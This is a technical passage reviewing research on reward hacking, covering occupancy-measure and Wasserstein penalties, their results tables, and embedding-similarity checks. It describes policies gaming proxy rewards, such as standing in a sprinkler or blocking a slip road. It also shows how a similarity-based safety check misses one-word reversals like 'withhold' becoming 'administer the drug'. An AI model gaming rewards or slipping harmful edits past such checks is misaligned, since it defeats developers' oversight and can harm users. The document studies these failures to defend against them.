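Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use occupancy measures to work out when a higher proxy reward guarantees a higher true reward. They assume the two rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy. A reward model that fits well meets the assumption. If its mean squared error under the base policy is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, r is at least 1 − ε.

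Measure the gain in each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. The theorem is

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r,

where χ² is the divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's.

The proof applies the χ² bound on averages to Z̃ − rZ, where Z̃ and Z are the proxy and true rewards, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. This difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy, so its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). That average equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, and rearranging gives the theorem.

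With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the subtracted term is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. The same bound on averages limits the proxy gain to √χ², so with r = 0.8 the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the policy achieves more than 60% of the largest proxy gain its χ² allows. With r = 0.3, the threshold is 95%. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where a better policy exists but the theorem can't guarantee any improvement.

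The theorem requires the new policy to reach only states and actions that the base policy can reach; otherwise χ² is infinite. This is a serious restriction, because the correlation r depends only on states and actions the base policy visits. An exploit anywhere else can have any proxy reward and any true reward without changing r. The theorem can cover an exploit that was rare under the base policy, although the subtracted term grows as the exploit gets rarer. In the 100-step example, √χ² is about 52, so with r = 0.8 the proxy would have to rise by more than 31 standard deviations, and no rise would be enough if the base policy never took the bad action.

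### Why a fixed penalty on actions can fail

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions can't give a similar guarantee for every environment. Their result covers any penalty computed by averaging an f-divergence, such as TV, KL or χ², over the states the new policy visits and then applying a fixed, strictly increasing function that is zero at zero. For each such penalty, there is an environment where some policy's proxy gain exceeds the penalty even though its true reward falls.

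In their construction, the agent can move from a good state to a bad one but can't return, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad state. Two further states, where the agent's choices make no difference, set the correlation to r. The base policy leaves the good state with probability 1 − γ per step, and the new policy leaves it with probability 2(1 − γ). With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the TV between the two policies' action distributions in the good state is 0.01, the proxy reward rises by about 0.083 standard deviations, and the true reward falls by the same amount. With γ = 0.999, the TV is only 0.001, but both rewards change by the same amounts because the agent has ten times as long to reach the bad state. The occupancy term √((1 − r²)χ²) is about 0.14 in both cases, which exceeds the proxy gain, so the occupancy theorem correctly gives no guarantee of improvement.

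The result depends on averaging the penalty over time and on choosing γ after fixing the penalty. Between the two cases, the average KL divergence between actions falls from about 0.0003 to 0.00003, but the discounted sum over all steps stays at about 0.03. In general, this discounted sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between occupancy measures. A large change in occupancy therefore does show up in the summed divergence between actions, but averaging over steps can make that divergence so small that a fixed penalty has little effect.

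### Five environments, two formulas and two objects

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison by penalizing policies for moving away from a base policy. Their five environments have the following rewards:

- **Traffic:** The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. An agent can raise average speed by stopping a car on a slip road so that traffic on the highway flows freely.
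- **Pandemic:** The proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdown measures.
- **Glucose:** The agent gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- **RLHF:** A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion.
- **Tomato gridworld:** A robot should water tomatoes, but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

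The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with different random seeds, at the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the values for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
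| State occupancy, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State-action occupancy, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy, for comparison | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Glucose control shows the effect most clearly. Neither penalty on actions beat the base policy, whereas the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy came close to −43.4, the result of a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but its patients typically have glucose levels far outside the healthy range because the small changes in dose build up, as in the 100-step example. Switching from actions to state-action pairs improved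 the χ² result by 27.2, while switching from KL to χ² improved the state-action result by only 1.3.

KL did better than χ² in 5 of the 13 direct comparisons: the action penalties in the pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, and the state penalties in traffic and the pandemic. The traffic result is less reassuring than its median suggests, because the standard deviation across runs was 22.6 thousand, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. In traffic, comparing states alone was no better than comparing actions, with either formula.

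In RLHF, the difference between 16.94 and 16.81 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. The formulas differed more in reliability. An AI judge preferred the χ² policies to the base policy 52% to 54% of the time, and the KL policies 12% to 54% of the time, because of reward hacking in one KL run. The χ² policies also beat the base policy over a hundredfold range of penalty weights, while the KL policies did so over only about a threefold range.

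The best weight for each method is the one with the highest true reward, but developers could not use true reward to choose a weight in practice. Other weights can do much worse. In glucose control, the strongest χ² penalty on state-action occupancy gave a true reward of −113.3, well below that of the base policy. The theorem rules out any fall in true reward at that weight if the optimizer solves the problem exactly, so either the optimization was inexact or the estimate of χ² must have been inaccurate.

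χ² is difficult to estimate because occupancy measures have no simple formula in large environments. Laidlaw and colleagues train a neural network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the two policies' situations, and its output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio. To keep training stable, they cap the penalty and discard the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate χ². The penalty can therefore be finite even when the true χ² is infinite.

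### Later tests of occupancy distances

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reran the χ² occupancy penalty in the same five environments. In glucose control, the penalty raised true reward from −79.7 to −49.7 thousand, close to the original result. In the pandemic environment, true reward fell from the base policy's −12.01 to −12.84. It rose in the other three environments. Liu and colleagues did not rerun the action penalties in the control tasks, so their results can show whether the occupancy penalty helps, but not whether it beats a penalty on actions.

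The gridworld result seems to depend on details of training. With a penalty weight of 0.05, Laidlaw and colleagues report a true reward of 7.99, while Liu and colleagues report 0.46. In their main comparison, which uses a different setting, Liu and colleagues report 9.10.

Liu and colleagues also found that the penalized policies still entered unseen regions. In the gridworld, the policy spent about 0.025% of its time on state-action pairs that the base policy had not visited in 1,000 sampled runs. This time can contribute 0.00025 × R_min to the average reward, where R_min is the worst possible reward, and the old data place no limit on R_min. Training the discriminator for longer cut the share to about 0.003% and also reduced it in the traffic environment. With better estimates of the density ratio, true reward rose in the pandemic and glucose environments but fell in traffic and the gridworld.

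Even an accurate distance doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) looked for a penalty weight that would rank a good policy above both a hacking policy and a safe reference policy, but such a weight may not exist. Suppose the good policy gains 1 in proxy reward at distance 1 from the reference, and the hacking policy gains 3 at distance 2. The weight would have to be below 1 for the good policy to beat the reference and above 2 for it to beat the hacking policy.

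They checked four gridworlds with ten seeds each, using both KL and the square root of χ² between occupancy measures. For policies that chose randomly but favoured high-value actions, a suitable weight existed for every seed in one gridworld and for no seeds in the other three. For policies that almost always chose the best action, a suitable weight existed for 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of seeds in the four gridworlds with the square root of χ², and for 40%, 50%, 0% and 0% with KL. The hacking policy was often too rewarding, or the good policy too far from the reference, for any weight to separate them.

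### What counts as a state for a language-model agent

None of these tests compares action and occupancy penalties in a language-model agent that takes many steps. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in this case, any f-divergence between the occupancy measures equals the same divergence between the answer distributions, averaged over prompts. For KL, this also holds if we treat each token as a separate action and add the divergences over the answer, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text.

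Laidlaw and colleagues expect comparing actions and comparing occupancies to give different results once developers train agents over many turns with tools. Whether the results differ depends on what we count as a state. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines an agent's state as the prompt plus the whole history of tool calls and their outputs, so only one sequence of events leads to each state. Tool outputs may be random, but for a given history and action their probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the density ratio. The KL divergence between occupancy measures therefore still equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between actions. With this definition of a state, a developer who already adds up KL over a whole run gains nothing by switching to occupancy.

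But people often care about the final state rather than the history. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes agents whose reward depends on tests of the environment's final state, regardless of the steps that led there. If an agent rewords every message but leaves the same files behind, the TV between histories can be 1 while the TV between final states is 0. Grouping histories by their final state can't increase TV, KL or χ², so a small divergence between histories guarantees a small one between final states.

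Constraining occupancy may be more useful when an agent reaches unfamiliar states. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) argues that a constraint on actions gives little guidance in states that the expert demonstrations never reached, whereas a constraint on occupancy favours actions that lead back to the expert's path. Applying an occupancy constraint to an agent that works with files and messages requires deciding which differences between states matter.

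## Whether closeness between outputs tracks harm

For text, developers can compute the ground distance in W1 from embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent words or passages. The resulting limit on average loss is useful only if outputs with nearby embeddings do similar amounts of harm.

### "Cat", "kitten" and "table"

Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue for such a distance with an example. A language model has to label a picture of a small cat. The base policy answers "cat", one new policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". If the base policy never used either new word, KL is infinite and TV is 1 for both new policies. These measures depend only on the probabilities of words, so they don't reflect that "kitten" is nearly right.

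W1 can distinguish a shift toward similar outputs from a shift toward dissimilar ones. Suppose "kitten" is at distance 0.3 from "cat" and "table" is at distance 1. Moving 10% of the total probability from "cat" to "kitten" then gives a W1 of 0.03, while moving it to "table" gives 0.1. W1 could separate a harmless greeting from an exploit in the same way, as long as the exploit lies further from the old answers than the greeting does.

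### From distances to a penalty on each token

Na and colleagues replace the KL penalty in RLHF with a Wasserstein penalty, which they compute at every token.

Each entry C_ij of the cost matrix is the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of tokens i and j. The embeddings come from the base policy and stay fixed during training.

**Transport.** At each point in an answer, the new policy and the base policy each give a distribution over the next token. A transport plan P pairs the two, with P_ij as the probability it matches between token i under the new policy and token j under the base policy. Finding the cheapest plan exactly would take too long, so they minimize

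Σ P_ij C_ij − H(P)/λ,

where H(P) is the plan's entropy, which is larger when the plan spreads probability over more pairs. As λ grows, the result approaches W1. They use λ = 100.

**Token penalties.** The best plan has the form

P_ij = exp(λ(φ_i + ψ_j − C_ij)).

The numbers φ_i and ψ_j are called dual variables. Up to a constant, φ_i is the rate at which the distance grows as the new policy gives token i more probability. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds these numbers by rescaling the rows and columns of exp(−λC) in turn until the plan matches both distributions. The policy then pays a penalty of βφ_i whenever it produces token i. If the base policy always answers "cat" and the entropy term is negligible, the penalty is β times each word's distance from "cat". (The paper's final formula for φ has the wrong sign, which would reward distant tokens. The penalties it reports rise with KL,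 so the code presumably has the right one.)

The full cost matrix is too large to store, so Na and colleagues keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and give all other pairs an infinite cost. At each step, they also keep only the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, plus the token produced, and merge the rest into one dummy token. With these shortcuts, training takes only 2.5% longer than with KL.

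The infinite costs remove part of W1's advantage. If "table" is not among the neighbours of "cat", no finite-cost plan can move probability between them. The penalty then presumably depends on the dummy token and on small constants that keep the calculation stable, not on how different the two words are.

### Win rates against KL

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and giving helpful and harmless replies in dialogues (HH-RLHF). A May 2024 version of GPT-4o judged each policy's answers against those of a policy trained with the usual reverse KL penalty. Each comparison used 50 randomly chosen prompts and was repeated five times.

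| Penalty | Win rate against reverse KL, TL;DR | Win rate against reverse KL, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.608 | 0.616 |
| χ² | 0.540 | 0.344 |
| TV | 0.052 | 0.376 |
| KL with its arguments reversed | 0.040 | 0.564 |

With 250 judgements, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about 0.03, so the Wasserstein policy's lead over the reverse-KL policy is clear, but its lead over χ² on TL;DR could be due to chance. With the larger Gemma-7B, the Wasserstein policy's win rate against reverse KL on TL;DR was only 0.532.

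TV probably scored very low because of how the experiment applied it. The TV penalty on a token is β × ½|1 − 1/u|, where u is the token's density ratio. Leaving out β, a token that has become twice as likely gets a penalty of ¼, and one that has become half as likely gets a penalty of ½. If the training algorithm treats this penalty as part of the reward, as it does for KL, it makes the second token rarer still and pushes the policy further from the base policy. To reduce TV, it should instead penalize the first token and reward the second by equal amounts. For KL with its arguments reversed, the penalty has the wrong sign for both tokens. The TV and reversed KL penalties had the lowest scores on TL;DR, which Na and colleagues attribute to exploding probability ratios.

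The win rates measure which answers a judge prefers. Na and colleagues did not test whether a policy found exploits, or track a separate measure of true reward during optimization. Their penalty also tends to be more lenient than KL. With both penalties scaled by their best weights and put on a common range, the Wasserstein penalty rose by only 0.579 for each unit of KL. A lenient penalty helps when the reward model is accurate, but it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

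It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the geometry of the embeddings. On TL;DR, increasing the Sinkhorn–Knopp iterations from 10 to 30 should make the distance more accurate, but it lowered the win rate from 0.608 to 0.536. With 5 iterations, the win rate was 0.328.

### One word can reverse an answer

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check that raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an instruction and its rewritten version falls below 0.60. Changing an instruction for patients who report chest tightness from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.9608. The check missed all 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning. Edits that weakened "must" to "should" or altered a quantity were among the hardest to tell from faithful rewordings.

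This can make a Wasserstein bound much too high or much too low. If we scale embeddings to length 1, the distance between two of them is √(2 − 2 × cosine), so the drug reversal moves the instruction by 0.28. One faithful rewording in the same tests had a similarity of 0.869, a distance of 0.51. Suppose giving the drug does harm of 100 and withholding it does none. The loss then changes by at least 100/0.28, or about 357, per unit of distance. With that steepness, the bound for a policy that only rewords its answers by 0.51 is 183, although the true change in harm is zero. If developers instead assume a steepness of 10 because most answers vary smoothly, the bound for the reversal is 2.8, far below the true change of 100. The W1 convergence theorem has the same problem because it needs a limit on how steeply the loss gradient changes with the data.

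Other studies find the same pattern with different edits:

- **Negation.** *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) changes "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants and gets a similarity of 0.96. Negating the sentence gives 0.98.
- **Numbers in answers.** Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. The correct answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, when chance is 50%.
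- **Measurements.** Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the strings look alike.
- **Code.** Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, compared functions that had security flaws with their patched versions. The average similarity under one model, CodeBERT, was 0.9988. In one patch, which changed how the code checks a version number, similarity was 0.96.

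*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem with negation to how embedding models learn. These models represent words by the contexts they appear in, and a statement and its denial appear in similar contexts.

Embeddings may still contain information about reversals despite these results. Frias points out that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by changing most of the words, so comparing the two mixes the effect of meaning with the effect of rewording. When Frias matched the overlap in wording, reversals moved the embedding further than faithful versions in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoder configurations gave a paraphrase a higher similarity than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test set had only ten pairs in each category, labeled by one annotator. *Similarity Is Not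 Logic* (2026) finds that in models that embed both images and text, adding "not" shifts the embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but the usual similarity score captures this shift poorly.

A better distance could therefore use the same embeddings. But an optimizer doesn't have to match the amount of rewording, and it can reach a harmful answer with a very small edit.

### Tokens, whole texts and consequences

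The penalty of Na and colleagues uses distances between single tokens, regardless of context. Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, studied token embeddings in 11 older models and found that opposites such as "hot" and "cold" often lie in the same cluster. Pairs of opposites within a cluster had similarities of 0.65 to 0.75, while the average for all pairs of tokens was 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.42 in BERT. A penalty based on distances between these embeddings would be smaller for replacing a word with its opposite than for replacing it with an unrelated word.

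In some models, most other pairs of tokens may be about equally far apart. The average similarity in MiniLM, which Korun also studied, was only 0.012, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.4. Some of the theory in *LLaCO* (2026), a text-generation paper, also relies on embeddings being nearly at right angles, which gives the same distance. If every pair were exactly 1.4 apart, W1 would equal 1.4 × TV. A Wasserstein distance on such embeddings therefore differs from TV mainly because it counts shifts of probability between close tokens as smaller. That is appropriate for "cat" and "kitten", but developers would have to check that opposites are not also close. Even close tokens can affect a model differently. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) finds irregularities in the space around many tokens, and infers that two prompts with the same meaning may produce responses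 that differ in stability.

Embedding whole texts takes context into account but compresses each text into a single list of numbers. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders to separate sentences from versions with negations, swapped roles or reversed spatial relations. The encoders became more sensitive to some of these edits, but a standard measure of search quality fell by 8% to 9% for three encoders and by 40% for the fourth, which suggests that one distance may not serve every purpose. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from 14 models of code in *Lost in the Latent Space*. Models that kept more information about how a program was written tended to be worse at grouping programs by what they do.

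A third option is to measure the distance between consequences, such as the doses patients receive or the files an agent leaves behind. This option extends the choice between comparing actions and comparing the states they lead to.

| Ground distance between | "Withhold the drug" becomes "Administer the drug" | Every answer gains a greeting | What developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Depends on how close the two verbs are | Depends on how close the greeting is to the usual first word | Token embeddings |
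| Whole texts | 0.28 in Frias's example | Probably small | An encoder tested on reversals |
| Consequences | Large | Zero, if the greeting affects nothing | A way to record or predict what each output leads to |

Comparing outputs by their consequences tracks harm most closely, but consequences are also the hardest to know in advance. At the extreme, we could define the distance between two outputs as the difference in the harm they do. The loss would then change by exactly 1 per unit of distance, and no output could violate the sensitivity bound. But calculating the distance would require knowing the harm of unseen outputs, which is what the bound was supposed to limit.

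A more useful distance would use quantities that developers can record without judging harm, such as units of insulin given or money transferred. If a wrong transfer costs at most the amount transferred, the way payments work limits how steeply harm can rise with the amount, even for instructions nobody has written before. For insulin, developers would need medical evidence about how quickly harm rises with the dose, including at doses the old policy never gave.

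### When a limit on steepness would be credible

The bound requires the loss to be Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of ground distance. A small L is credible only if outputs that differ greatly in harm are much further apart than harmless rewordings. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves the bound unchanged, because L falls by the same factor.

Adding a verifier, a second model that checks whether two texts recommend the same action, can increase the separation. Suppose we add 10 to the embedding distance when the actions differ. The drug reversal is then 10.28 away from the original, so a steepness of about 9.7 is enough. The limit for the harmless rewording falls from 183 to 5. Ralev and colleagues offer some support for this approach. They found that small verifiers that compared two texts token by token rejected reversed sentences better than the distance between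 whole-text embeddings did.

Such a verifier needs testing on examples its developers did not write. Frias tried to repair the safety check by adjusting for overlap in wording. The adjusted check had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on one set of instructions but 0.533 on a set written separately (guessing gives 0.5). Replacing the check with a model trained to detect contradictions didn't help on the second set either.

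Even an accurate verifier doesn't guarantee a small L, because the limit must hold for every pair of outputs. If the verifier misses the drug reversal, the distance falls back to 0.28 and L rises back to 357. An optimizer will tend to find such a pair if the reward model overrates the harmful answer.

We can allow for some misses by using a weaker bound. Take the cheapest plan for moving probability from the old outputs to the new ones, and let m be the share of probability it moves between pairs that break the limit L. If the loss lies between a and b, the average loss changes by at most

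L × W1 + (b − a) × m.

The first term covers the pairs that obey the limit, and the second bounds the rest the way TV does. With losses between 0 and 100 and m = 0.01, the misses add at most 1. People would have to examine outputs from the new policy to estimate m, because the verifier can't identify the reversals it misses.
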